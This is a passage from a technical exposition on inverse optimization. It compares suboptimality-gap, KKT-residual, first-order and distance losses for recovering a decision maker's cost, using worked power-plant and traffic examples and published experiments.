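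*Varied signals* are the only one of these repairs that adds information about the operator. In the earlier example with a levy of $u$ per unit on plant 1, let $d=\theta_2-\theta_1$ be the amount by which plant 1 is cheaper before the levy. The two corners tie only when $d=u$, so if the levy varies, no single $d$ can make the operator indifferent on every day. Suppose the true $d$ is 2 and the analyst observes eight days with levies of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. An operator who makes no errors runs $(6,4)$ on the first four days and $(2,8)$ on the last four, and every $d$ from 1.5 to 2.5 has a gap of zero. If the operator mistakenly runs $(2,8)$ on the day with a levy of 1, the total gap is smallest for $d$ between 1 and 1.5, where it equals 2. This range excludes the true value, but the analyst still learns that plant 1 is cheaper before the levy and roughly by how much. The positive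 minimum also shows that no $d$ explains all eight decisions.

This repair assumes that the operator's own costs stay the same while the levy changes, and that the analyst knows exactly how the levy enters the bill. Varying demand from 10 to 12 units again doesn't help, because equal costs still make the operator indifferent between the two cheapest corners every day.

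## Losses that measure violated optimality conditions

A loss can measure how far the observed decision is from satisfying the KKT conditions under a candidate $\theta$, since these conditions hold exactly at an optimum. Computing this residual takes only the constraints and the gradient of the cost at the observed decision, whereas the suboptimality gap requires finding the lowest cost under each candidate, either with a solver or through the dual. For many nonlinear costs, fitting $\theta$ by minimizing the residual is a convex program. However, the residual is harder to interpret than the gap.

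### The KKT residual loss

Keshavarz and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known functions, $f_\theta=\sum_k\theta_k\phi_k$, and write the constraints as $g_i(x,u)\le0$. For each observed decision $\hat x$ they define two kinds of residual:

$$r^{\text{stat}}=\sum_k\theta_k\nabla\phi_k(\hat x,u)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\hat x,u),\qquad r^{\text{comp}}_i=\lambda_i\,g_i(\hat x,u).$$

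The *stationarity residual* is the part of the cost gradient that the constraint gradients, weighted by their dual prices $\lambda_i$, do not cancel. The *complementarity residual* of a constraint is its dual price times its slack, up to a sign. For the two power plants, the stationarity residuals are $\theta_1-p+q_1$ and $\theta_2-p+q_2$, and the complementarity residuals have magnitudes $p(x_1+x_2-10)$, $q_1(6-x_1)$ and $q_2(8-x_2)$.

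Nobody observes the prices, so the method chooses them together with $\theta$. All observations share one $\theta$, but each gets fresh prices, because the value of an extra unit of demand or capacity changes with the signal. The estimate solves

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta,\;\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^N\ge0}\ \sum_{j=1}^N h\big(r^{\text{stat}}_j,\,r^{\text{comp}}_j\big),$$

where $\Theta$ is a convex set of candidates and $h$ is a convex penalty that is zero only when every residual is zero.

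As in the inverse of a linear program, the slacks and gradients at an observed decision are known numbers. Every residual is therefore linear in the unknown weights and prices, so the fitting problem is a convex program. The functions $\phi_k$ can be exponentials or fifth powers of the decision without making the fit any harder. This argument fails if the constraints are also unknown, because the conditions then multiply unknown prices by unknown constraint parameters, as Chan and colleagues show. The program omits violations of the constraints themselves because no choice of $\theta$ or prices can change them.

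The penalty determines how the misfit is spread across the residuals. Minimizing a sum of squares favors many small residuals over a few large ones. Keshavarz and colleagues also mention the Huber penalty and a penalty with a dead zone. The Huber penalty grows only linearly for large residuals, so outliers have less influence. The dead-zone penalty is zero for residuals below a threshold.

Under unit costs of 3 and 5, the plan $(2,8)$ costs 46 and has a suboptimality gap of 8. If the prices had to match the costs exactly, the best choice would be $p=5$ and $q_1=2$, and the 4 unused units at plant 1 would give a complementarity residual of $4\times2=8$, the same as the gap. Minimizing the sum of squared residuals instead gives roughly $p=4.03$ and $q_1=0.06$, with stationarity residuals of about $-0.97$ and $0.97$ and a complementarity residual of 0.24. This compromise keeps every residual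 below 1 in absolute value, even though the gap is 8.

### Zero weights and known weights

Zero weights and other degenerate solutions make every residual zero here too. Keshavarz and colleagues deal with them by fixing the weight of one term at 1, if the analyst knows that term. For example, a consumer's objective is the money spent minus the utility of the goods, and the analyst knows the spending term because the prices are known. The remaining weights must be nonnegative and the functions convex and nonconstant.

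When the objective has no known term, setting an arbitrary weight to 1 is usually harmless if the data fit perfectly, but it can decide the answer if they don't. Suppose the log contains only the wasteful plan $(6,5)$, and the penalty is the sum of squares. If the analyst sets the cost of plant 2 to 1, any cost from 0 to 0.5 for plant 1 gives the best fit. If the analyst instead sets the cost of plant 1 to 1, the best fit gives plant 2 a cost of 0.5. In both cases, the plant whose cost was left free comes out cheaper. All residuals grow in proportion to the weights and prices, so minimizing the penalty favors small values for any free weight.

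The same thing happens in an example from *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017), where the decision maker balances two objectives. The observed decision had objective values of 13.250 and 9.650. With one normalization, the method of Keshavarz and colleagues predicted values of 7.244 and 11.910. With the second weight set to 1 instead, the predicted values were 11.910 and 7.244.

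### Three tests of the KKT method

Keshavarz and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems, using a sum-of-squares penalty. In the first, a consumer bought 5 products at prices between 8 and 12. The true utility was a sum of square roots, while the candidates were concave quadratic functions, so none of them could be exactly right. The data had no noise, because the consumer always chose optimally and the choices were recorded exactly. After 200 observations, the relative error was 5.4% on the training data and 6% on new data. This small gap suggests that most of the error came from using the wrong family of functions and that more data would not have helped much.

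The second problem was to imitate a controller for a system with 10 state variables and 4 inputs. At each step, the original controller solved a planning problem over many future steps. Keshavarz and colleagues wanted a controller that needed less computation, so theirs planned only one step ahead and represented all later costs with a quadratic function of the next state. They knew the immediate cost, which served as the fixed term, and learned the quadratic function from the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. They then repeated all 1,000 steps using the new controller and the same random disturbances. The average cost was 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the original controller.

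This result is the most relevant of the three for anyone who wants to act on a learned objective, because it compares the costs the two controllers incurred, while the other tests compare predicted decisions with observed ones. But it comes from a design problem, so it doesn't test whether the method finds a true objective.

In the third problem, 3 producers supplied 5 consumers over a network. No term of the objective was known, so the weights had to sum to 1. The method fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to each producer's cost from 240 observations. The average error in predicted production was 7.8% on the training data and 9.6% on new data.

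### The first-order loss and traffic equilibrium

The second loss comes from the study of equilibria. Drivers in a city don't jointly minimize anything. Each of them picks a route, and the traffic settles when nobody can get there faster by switching. Transport researchers call this a *Wardrop equilibrium*. It satisfies a *variational inequality*: if $c(x)$ lists the travel time on each road under the traffic flow $x$, then

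$$c(x^*)\cdot(x-x^*)\ge0\quad\text{for every possible flow }x.$$

The inequality means that if travel times are held at their equilibrium values, rerouting traffic cannot reduce the total time. In a *Nash equilibrium* of a game, no player gains by changing only their own action. Such an equilibrium satisfies an inequality of the same form if the players choose from convex sets and their payoffs are smooth and concave in their own actions. The minimizer of a smooth convex cost over a convex set also satisfies an inequality of this form, with the gradient of the cost in place of $c$.

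Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*, turned the inequality around and looked for the function that makes observed flows or prices an approximate equilibrium. For a single decision maker, the violation of the inequality is the *first-order loss*

$$\ell_\theta(\hat x,u)=\max_{x\in X(u)}\ \nabla f_\theta(\hat x,u)\cdot(\hat x-x).$$

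This is the largest reduction in cost achievable over the feasible set under a linear approximation of the cost at $\hat x$. The quantity predates its use in inverse optimization. *Anchored Extra-Proximal Methods* (2026), on algorithms for variational inequalities, lists it as a common measure of accuracy, under the names strong gap, primal gap and Stampacchia gap.

If the cost is linear in the decision, its gradient is $\theta$ everywhere, and the loss becomes

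$$\max_{x\in X(u)}\theta\cdot(\hat x-x)=\theta\cdot\hat x-\min_{x\in X(u)}\theta\cdot x,$$

which is the suboptimality gap. The two separate once the cost curves. Suppose the operator's cost is $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and the plan is $(6,4)$. The gradient is $(12,8)$, so moving 4 units from plant 1 to plant 2 seems to save $4\times12-4\times8=16$. In fact that move raises the cost from 52 to 68. The best plan is $(5,5)$, which costs 50, so the gap is only 2. For convex costs the first-order loss is never below the gap.

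Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues remark that the KKT and first-order losses are harder to interpret than the gap. This example supports their view for curved costs, but in traffic the first-order loss is the total time drivers could save by switching roads if travel times stayed the same. If 600 drivers use a road that takes 30 minutes and 400 use a parallel road that takes 28, each of the 600 could save 2 minutes, so the loss is 1,200 driver-minutes. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prefer the gap for a single decision maker, but they concede that the first-order loss remains easy to minimize when several parties act strategically.

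### Slack variables, clipping and norms

To fit $\theta$, Bertsimas and colleagues give each observation a slack variable $\varepsilon_j$ and apply linear programming duality to the inner maximum. With linear constraints $A_jx\ge b_j$, the program is

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta,\,y,\,\varepsilon}\ \|\varepsilon\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_j^\top y_j=\nabla f_\theta(\hat x_j,u_j),\quad y_j\ge0,\quad \nabla f_\theta(\hat x_j,u_j)\cdot\hat x_j-b_j\cdot y_j\le\varepsilon_j.$$

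The first constraint requires stationarity to hold exactly. The left side of the last constraint then equals the sum of each constraint's slack times its multiplier. The first-order loss is therefore the KKT residual loss with stationarity imposed as a constraint and the complementarity terms summed. The observed decision is again data, so the program is convex whenever the gradient is linear in $\theta$.

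A slack variable only has to be at least as large as the loss. For an allowed decision, the loss is never negative, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon_j$ equals the loss. For a disallowed decision, such as the impossible log entry $(6.3,\,3.6)$, the loss can be negative, like the gap. A slack of zero then satisfies the constraint and adds nothing to the norm, so the program in effect clips the loss at zero. Bertsimas and colleagues also impose $\varepsilon\ge0$ explicitly in one version. Clipping prevents an impossible entry from offsetting the errors of other days, but every $\theta$ with a negative loss on that entry then fits it equally well.

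Even with linear costs, this method can give a different estimate from the average gap, because it clips the losses and then combines them through a norm. In the earlier example, the operator faces a levy on plant 1 on eight days, and the true cost advantage at plant 1 is $d=2$ before the levy. If the operator mistakenly runs $(2,8)$ when the levy is 1, the sum of the slacks is smallest for any $d$ from 1 to 1.5, as is the average gap, but the largest slack is smallest at $d=1.25$. If the mistake happens on the day without a levy instead, the sum is still smallest from 1 to 1.5, but the largest slack is now smallest at 0.75, because the worst mistake determines that estimate.

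Bertsimas and colleagues tested their method on a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 intersections and 76 road segments. The task was to recover a function $g$ from traffic counts. The travel time on a segment was its empty-road time multiplied by $g(t)$, where $t$ is the traffic divided by the segment's capacity, and the true function was $g(t)=1+0.15\,t^4$. They generated 40 observations and raised the demands and the resulting flows by random amounts of up to 10%. They used half of the data for tuning and fitted a cubic polynomial to the other half. The fitted curves lay very close to the true function, although a cubic cannot equal it.

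On 500 new observations, the average slack was 6.5% of the lowest possible travel cost, and the predicted flows differed from the observed ones by 5.5% on average. The noise added to the flows averaged 5%, so it may account for a large part of the prediction error. Each segment's travel time depended only on its own traffic, so the equilibrium also minimizes a single function. The experiment therefore doesn't test the harder equilibria for which no such function exists.

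Bertsimas and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the expected slack of a new observation exceeds the average slack in the training data by at most an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source and that all observed decisions are feasible. Because the guarantee covers only the slack, a function that fits the training data well should also fit new data well, but it may still differ from the true function.

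In another experiment by Bertsimas and colleagues, two firms set prices under a price cap, and 250 observations recorded the equilibrium exactly. They recovered the parameters of marginal revenue when they assumed the correct formula for it, but when they allowed any smooth function, they found a band of other functions that also had zero slack on every observation. All of these functions cross zero in the same place, which determines the price a firm chooses when the cap doesn't bind. The data didn't restrict them elsewhere, and more observations of the same kind would not have changed that.

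### The units of a residual

The KKT residual loss adds residuals that have different units, a flaw that the gap and the first-order loss avoid. If the operator's costs are in euros per unit of output, the stationarity residuals are too, but the complementarity residuals are in euros. Their relative weights in the sum therefore depend on the unit in which the log records output.

Suppose the analyst knows that plant 2 costs 5 per unit and sees the plan $(6,5)$, which wastes one unit. A price of $p$ then gives a complementarity residual of $p$ and a stationarity residual of $5-p$ at plant 2. The sum of their squares is smallest at $p=2.5$. Plant 1 is at full capacity, so the price $q_1$ on its capacity can cover the difference between $p$ and any lower $\theta_1$ without adding to the loss. Any $\theta_1$ from 0 to 2.5 therefore gives the best fit.

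If the log records the same plan in units a tenth as large, plant 2 costs 0.5 per small unit and 10 small units are wasted. The same calculation gives a price of about 0.005 per small unit, or 0.05 per original unit, and the best-fitting $\theta_1$ lies between 0 and 0.05. If the log also contains one day at $(2,8)$, the best fit is a single value, which also depends on the unit. The table gives all estimates in the original units.

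| Unit in which the log records output | Estimated cost of plant 1 from (6,5) alone | Estimated cost from (6,5) and (2,8) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the original unit | 0 to 0.05 | 1.71 |
| Original unit | 0 to 2.5 | 3.55 |
| Ten original units | 0 to 4.95 | 4.96 |

In all three rows, the suboptimality gap gives 0 to 5 and exactly 5. The KKT estimates approach these values as the unit grows, because the stationarity residuals then dominate the sum and force the prices to match the costs.

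Even the stationarity residuals alone can have different units if the components of the decision do. A generator's schedule includes megawatt-hours and start-ups, so one stationarity residual is in euros per megawatt-hour and another is in euros per start-up, and the penalty adds them. The analyst can convert each residual to euros by multiplying it by a typical size of the corresponding component, but the estimate then depends on the sizes chosen.

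*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) uses a version of this loss that adds the squared constraint violation, the squared stationarity residual and the absolute value of the total complementarity. These terms have different units, so the choice of currency changes their relative weights. Converting euros to cents multiplies the squared stationarity term by 10,000 and the complementarity term by 100 but leaves the constraint violation unchanged.

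The first-order loss multiplies a cost per unit by a change in units, so it is always in euros. In a game, however, it adds the possible gains of all players, so stating one firm's profits in thousands of euros and another's in euros changes each firm's weight in the loss.

### When these losses suit the data

None of these choices matters much when the data are exact. If the true objective is among the candidates, it makes every residual zero whatever the units or penalty, and the convex program finds it or another objective that explains all the decisions. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, note that both methods solve the noise-free problem in polynomial time, but prove that with noisy decisions neither is guaranteed to find the right objective, however much data there is. An analyst who copies the decisions of a computer program, as in the controller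 experiment, has exact data.

Smooth problems whose optimum lies inside the constraints are also favourable. The prices are zero at such an optimum, so the stationarity residual is just the gradient of the cost. If the cost is $\tfrac{k}{2}(x-\theta)^2$, the gradient at $\hat x$ is $k(\hat x-\theta)$, so the residual is proportional to the distance between the observed decision and the best one. If the curvature $k$ is known, minimizing the squared residuals is ordinary least squares. By contrast, a linear cost has the same gradient at every plan, so all the information about a poor decision must come from the slacks and their prices.

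In the third case, the analyst has no forward solver, or has one that is too slow to call thousands of times. Both methods need only the constraints and the slopes at the observed decisions. In an equilibrium model, the analyst also doesn't have to choose among several equilibria, because the program only checks the observed one. Decisions at a boundary, such as a price at a regulated cap, need no special treatment, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues point out that several influential studies of demand had to assume that such prices don't occur.

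First-order losses don't work for discrete decisions, because the slope of the cost doesn't show whether a different whole-number plan would have a lower cost. They can also mislead when the cost isn't convex, because they are zero even at a local minimum far from the best decision.

The methods also require observing the full decision. If a city counts traffic on only half of its roads, the analyst cannot compute the residuals. Bayen and Thai (2018), in *Imputing a variational inequality function or a convex objective function*, raise both this objection and the sensitivity to measurement error. Their remedy is to minimize a weighted sum of the distance from the observations and either a KKT residual or a duality gap.

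## Distance between predicted and observed decisions

The gap and the residuals measure how far an observed decision is from being optimal, mostly in units of cost. An analyst who wants to forecast decisions can instead compare what a candidate objective predicts with what the decision maker did. The *distance loss* is the squared distance from the observed decision to the nearest decision that is optimal under $\theta$:

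$$\ell^{\text{dist}}_\theta(\hat x,u)=\min_{x\in X^\theta(u)}\|\hat x-x\|^2,$$

where $X^\theta(u)$ is the set of allowed decisions with the lowest cost under $\theta$. If the operator of the two plants runs $(6,4)$ and the candidate makes plant 1 more expensive, the prediction is $(2,8)$ and the loss is $4^2+4^2=32$.

Aswani and colleagues built their method on this loss, and Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call it the predictability loss. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) lists it and the suboptimality gap as the two most common choices.

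### Why it suits prediction

Doubling $\theta$ doubles the gap but leaves the distance unchanged, because the predicted decision stays the same. The loss also works for impossible observations. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) describes the loss as moving the observed decision until it is both allowed and optimal, and penalizing the size of the move. Under the absolute gap, costs that predict $(2,8)$ could fit the impossible log entry $(6.3,\,3.6)$ perfectly. The squared distance from that entry is about 38 to $(2,8)$ and only 0.25 to $(6,4)$.

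The main argument for the loss is statistical. Suppose each observation is the truly best decision plus noise, $\hat x=x^*+w$, and the noise averages zero whatever the signal. Suppose also that each candidate almost always has a single best decision $x^\theta$. Then

$$\|\hat x-x^\theta\|^2=\|x^*-x^\theta\|^2+2\,w\cdot(x^*-x^\theta)+\|w\|^2.$$

On average the middle term vanishes, and the last term is the same for every $\theta$. The expected distance loss therefore equals the expected squared decision error plus a constant, as Li, Wu and Mao (2025) state in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*. The analyst never sees $x^*$ and so cannot compute the decision error, but can still minimize it by minimizing the distance to the noisy observed decisions. The consistency theorems for this loss build on the same idea.

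The assumption that noise averages zero suits measurement error better than an operator's mistakes. A corner of the feasible region is not an average of other feasible plans, so noise around a corner can average zero only if some observations fall outside the region. An operator whose best plan is the corner $(6,4)$ can err only by choosing another feasible plan, so these errors do not average zero.

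Distance also depends on how the analyst records a decision. Suppose a delivery route is a list with an entry for each stretch of road, 1 if the route uses it and 0 if it doesn't. The squared distance between two routes is then the number of stretches that appear in one but not the other, so an alley counts as much as a motorway. If the components have different units, the analyst has to choose weights, as with the stationarity residuals.

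### Why the loss jumps

In a linear program, the best decision stays at one corner while the costs change slightly, and then switches to another corner all at once. The distance loss switches with it. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a cost vector that rotates by an infinitesimal angle and sends the nearest optimal decision to a different corner. The two plants show the same thing in numbers, for an observed plan of $(6,4)$:

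| Costs $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ | Predicted plan | Suboptimality gap | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.90) | (6,4) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (6,4) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (2,8) | 0.08 | 32 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | (2,8) | 3.2 | 32 |

The gap grows steadily from zero once the ranking of the plants is wrong. The distance loss has zero slope except where the plants' costs are equal, so it doesn't show a learning algorithm which way to adjust its estimate.

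The jumps disappear if the cost is strictly convex in the decision, as Aswani and colleagues prove for convex problems with a bounded feasible set that has an interior. Each candidate then has exactly one best decision, which moves continuously with $\theta$. The loss may still be nonconvex. For example, if the cost is $\tfrac12x^2-\theta x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the best decision is $\theta$, or the nearer endpoint if $\theta$ lies outside the interval. With an observed decision of 0.9, the loss is 0 at $\theta=0.9$ and 0.01 at $\theta=1.5$. A convex function with these values would be at most 0.005 at the midpoint, $\theta=1.2$, but the loss there is 0.01.

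### Why minimizing it is hard

Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the expected distance loss is NP-hard, so a fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof starts from a three-way table $\psi_{\alpha\beta\gamma}$, such as sales by product, city and month. The best *rank-one approximation* assigns a number $a_\alpha$ to each product, $b_\beta$ to each city and $c_\gamma$ to each month to minimize the total squared difference between $a_\alpha b_\beta c_\gamma$ and $\psi_{\alpha\beta\gamma}$. Finding the best approximation is NP-hard for three-way tables, although standard linear algebra finds it efficiently for two-way tables.

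To turn this into inverse optimization, let the signal be a randomly chosen cell $(\alpha,\beta,\gamma)$ and let the observed decision be the number in that cell. The parameter vector $\theta$ contains all the $a$'s, $b$'s and $c$'s, and the forward problem is

$$\min_x\ (x-a_\alpha b_\beta c_\gamma)^2.$$

The solution is $x=a_\alpha b_\beta c_\gamma$. Its squared distance from the observed decision is therefore $(\psi_{\alpha\beta\gamma}-a_\alpha b_\beta c_\gamma)^2$, and the average of this distance over the cells is the error in approximating the table. A fast algorithm that always minimized the distance loss could therefore also find the best rank-one approximation quickly.

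The forward problem in this proof is very easy. The difficulty arises because $\theta$ enters the cost as a product of three unknowns. Most applications use costs that are linear in $\theta$, but minimizing the distance loss can be hard for these too. Suppose the decision $x$ is a number between $-1$ and 1 with cost $-(\theta\cdot u)x$, so that the best decision is 1 when $\theta\cdot u$ is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. If the observed decisions are all 1 or $-1$, each wrong prediction has a loss of 4, and minimizing the distance loss means finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes, which is known to be NP-hard. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues make a more general comparison with classification, where people also care about one loss, the number of mistakes, but minimize a convex substitute.

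Some instances are easy to solve. For example, if the cost is $x^2-2(\theta+u)x$ and there are no constraints, the best decision is $\theta+u$, so the best estimate of $\theta$ is the average of $\hat x-u$ over the observations.

### Bounding the cost by its dual

Minimizing the distance loss requires choosing $\theta$ and, for each observation, a decision $x_i$ that is optimal under $\theta$ and close to $\hat x_i$. The slacks depend on the unknown $x_i$, unlike in the KKT residual loss, so a solver has to work out for each observation which constraints are tight.

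Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues tried this approach with a branch-and-bound solver, which splits the problem into cases according to which constraints are tight. With 10 decision variables and 10 signal variables, the solver found no feasible solution within its limit of 2,000 iterations when there were more than 10 observations.

Aswani and colleagues replace complementary slackness with the dual. For given prices $\lambda\ge0$, let $h_\theta(\lambda,u)$ be the floor that those prices put under the cost, which for the two plants is $10p-6q_1-8q_2$. An allowed decision is optimal exactly when its cost is no higher than some such floor. They then relax both requirements by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

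$$\min_{\theta,\,x_i,\,\lambda_i}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\hat x_i-x_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(x_i,u_i)-h_\theta(\lambda_i,u_i)\le\varepsilon,\quad g(x_i,u_i)\le\varepsilon,\quad\lambda_i\ge0.$$

For any positive $\varepsilon$, the best value of this program is a continuous function of $\theta$. For example, suppose the operator runs $(6,4)$ and we relax only the cost, by $\varepsilon=0.08$. Under costs of 0.51 and 0.49, the plan $(6,4)$ is 0.08 more expensive than $(2,8)$, so it still counts as optimal and the loss is zero. Under 0.52 and 0.48, the nearest plan within 0.08 of the minimum cost is $(4,6)$, and the loss is 8. Under 0.54 and 0.46, the nearest such plan is $(3,7)$, and the loss is 18. As plant 1 becomes more expensive, the loss increases toward 32 without a jump.

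As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the minimizers of the relaxed loss approach those of the exact one. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the relaxed loss tolerates small errors in the ranking of the plants. Because $\varepsilon$ is measured in units of cost, the scale of $\theta$ matters again.

### Searching a grid

The relaxed program is still not convex, because $\theta$ multiplies $x_i$ in the cost. If $\theta$ is fixed, however, it becomes convex and splits into a separate small problem for each observation. The *enumeration algorithm* of Aswani and colleagues uses this directly:

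1. Lay a grid over the possible values of $\theta$.
2. At each grid point, solve the convex problems and average the squared distances.
3. Return the grid point with the smallest average.

The loss must be continuous, or a grid search can miss a narrow minimum between two points. If the cost is strictly convex, the exact loss is already continuous and $\varepsilon$ can be zero. Otherwise, Aswani and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ and the grid spacing by cross-validation, which tests each choice on held-out data.

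The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each parameter ranges from $-1$ to 1 and every value must be within 0.01 of a grid point, one parameter needs 100 points and five need 10 billion. Aswani and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five parameters, which means using a much coarser grid. They argue that this many parameters is enough for many economic models, in which two or three numbers describe a person's preferences. For larger problems, they first smooth the observed decisions across similar signals and then minimize the suboptimality gap of the smoothed decisions, which is a convex problem when the cost is linear in $\theta$.

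Other methods avoid the grid. *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level* (2016) solves the dual-based program with a general nonlinear solver. On 200 simulated problems with one unknown parameter, the estimates were close to the truth from random starting guesses. Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models*, use block coordinate descent, which optimizes one group of unknowns at a time while holding the rest fixed, and report that it is faster than standard commercial solvers on large synthetic problems. NP-hardness doesn't rule out such results, but a method that improves its guess step by step can stop at a local minimum.

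### How the losses are ordered

If the cost curves enough, an analyst can control the distance by minimizing one of the easier losses. Let $\gamma\ge0$ be the largest number for which

$$f_\theta(y,u)\ \ge\ f_\theta(x,u)+\nabla f_\theta(x,u)\cdot(y-x)+\frac\gamma2\|y-x\|^2$$

holds for all allowed decisions $x$ and $y$. The first two terms on the right are the straight-line approximation of the cost at $x$, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly the cost rises above it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, for an allowed decision and a convex, differentiable cost,

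$$\text{first-order loss}\ \ge\ \text{suboptimality gap}\ \ge\ \frac\gamma2\times\text{squared distance}.$$

Setting $x=\hat x$ in the condition, dropping the last term, which is never negative, and rearranging gives $f_\theta(\hat x,u)-f_\theta(y,u)\le\nabla f_\theta(\hat x,u)\cdot(\hat x-y)$ for every $y$. Maximizing each side over $y$ gives the first inequality, since the maximum is the gap on the left and the first-order loss on the right.

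For the second inequality, take $x=x^\theta$, an optimal decision, and $y=\hat x$:

$$f_\theta(\hat x,u)-f_\theta(x^\theta,u)\ \ge\ \nabla f_\theta(x^\theta,u)\cdot(\hat x-x^\theta)+\frac\gamma2\|\hat x-x^\theta\|^2.$$

The left side is the gap. The first term on the right cannot be negative, because if it were, a small step from $x^\theta$ toward $\hat x$ would lower the objective value, and $x^\theta$ would not be optimal. Dropping that term gives the result.

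So the squared distance is at most $2/\gamma$ times the gap. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that minimizing the gap gives at least as strong a guarantee on the distance as minimizing the first-order loss, because the gap is the smaller loss. That conclusion depends on using the factor $2/\gamma$ for both losses. Taking $x=\hat x$ and $y=x^\theta$ and keeping the curvature term shows that the first-order loss is at least the gap plus $\tfrac\gamma2$ times the squared distance. Combined with the first bound, this means the squared distance is also at most $1/\gamma$ times the first-order loss, which is sometimes the tighter bound.

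For linear costs $\gamma=0$, and the second inequality reduces to the gap being nonnegative. No better constant exists, because when the operator runs $(6,4)$ and plant 1 is slightly more expensive under $\theta$, the squared distance is 32 while the gap can be arbitrarily small. For any fixed pair of unequal costs the gap bounds the distance, but the bound becomes useless as the costs approach each other. Conversely, a decision close to an optimal one always has a small gap, because a linear cost changes by at most the length of $\theta$ times the distance moved.

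### All the losses on one decision

The cost $\tfrac12x^2-\theta x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 has $\gamma=1$. Let $\theta=1.5$ and the observed decision be 0.9. The cost falls over the whole interval, so the best decision is 1 and the squared distance is $0.1^2=0.01$. The observed decision costs $0.405-1.35=-0.945$ and the best one costs $-1$, so the gap is 0.055. The slope at 0.9 is $0.9-1.5=-0.6$. The first-order loss is the saving from moving to 1 if the slope stayed constant, which is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$.

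The KKT residual depends on a multiplier $q$ for the constraint $x\le1$. The stationarity residual is $q-0.6$ and the complementary slackness residual is $0.1q$. The sum of their squares is smallest at $q\approx0.594$, where it is about 0.0036.

These numbers satisfy the ordering, $0.06\ge0.055\ge0.005$, and the first-order loss equals the gap plus half the squared distance. The first-order loss gives the tighter bound on the squared distance here, 0.06 compared with 0.11 from the gap. For the plan $(6,4)$ under the cost $x_1^2+x_2^2$, where $\gamma=2$, the gap gives the tighter bound. The gap of 2 limits the squared distance to 2, which is its actual value, while the first-order loss of 16 limits it only to 8.

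The sizes of different losses are not comparable, since the gap is in units of cost and the squared distance is in squared units of the decision. What matters is how each loss ranks the candidates for the same observation of 0.9:

| $\theta$ | Predicted decision | First-order loss | Suboptimality gap | Squared distance | Squared KKT residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.072 |
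| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.205 | 0.01 | 0.044 |

All four losses are smallest at 0.9, but they rank the other values differently. The gap is much smaller at 0.8 than at 1.5, the first-order loss and the KKT residual are smaller at 1.5, and the distance is the same at both. Above 1 the distance loss is constant, because every such $\theta$ predicts the same decision. The other three keep growing with $\theta$, so they penalize a large $\theta$ for an observation that may differ from the endpoint only because of noise.

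Because of the flat stretch, we also cannot distinguish $\theta=1$ from $\theta=3$ using decisions at the endpoint. Aswani and colleagues give a similar example and show that a varying signal removes the ambiguity. Suppose the cost is $\tfrac12x^2-(\theta+u)x$, where $u$ is the signal. On a day with $u=-1$, the best decision for $\theta=1.5$ is 0.5, which is inside the interval and therefore determines $\theta$.

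### Ties

The distance loss measures the distance from an observed decision to the *nearest* optimal decision, so when all allowed decisions tie, the loss is zero for each of them. The zero vector therefore fits perfectly under this loss too. For the ten-day record of nine plans $(6,4)$ and one plan $(2,8)$, the average squared distance is 3.2 if plant 1 is cheaper, 28.8 if plant 2 is cheaper, and zero if the costs are equal.

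Unlike the gap, the distance loss reflects the nine-to-one split whenever the costs differ. If the analyst rules out ties, for example by requiring the costs to differ by at least 0.02, every remaining candidate with the lowest loss ranks the plants correctly. The relaxation by $\varepsilon$ works against this because it widens the single uninformative minimum into an interval. With $\varepsilon=0.08$, both plans count as optimal whenever the costs differ by 0.02 or less.

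With a fixed signal and linear costs, some tie is always among the best fits. A tie makes a whole side of the feasible region optimal instead of one corner, which only adds decisions to the optimal set, and a larger set cannot be farther from the observations. Chan and colleagues note that the search can therefore skip the grid and try only the rows of the constraint matrix, so the estimate can jump as it does with the gap. They describe a remedy by Gupta and Zhang, which measures the distance only to optimal corners. With this remedy, a plan of $(5,5)$ has a loss of 2 under equal costs instead of zero. Both observed plans in the ten-day record are corners, so the tie remains among the best fits there.

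Switching losses doesn't solve the problem either, even with exact data. In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) study an attacker who sends signals to a system, sees only its decisions and tries to recover the linear model that turns signals into costs. They consider every loss that is zero exactly when all observed decisions are optimal, and prove that, for a given feasible region, either all such losses identify the model up to scale or none does, even if the attacker sees the response to every signal. If each component of the decision can vary freely between 0 and 1, none of these losses identifies the model, because each component then depends only on the sign of its own cost. If a budget is added that forces trade-offs between the components, all of them do.

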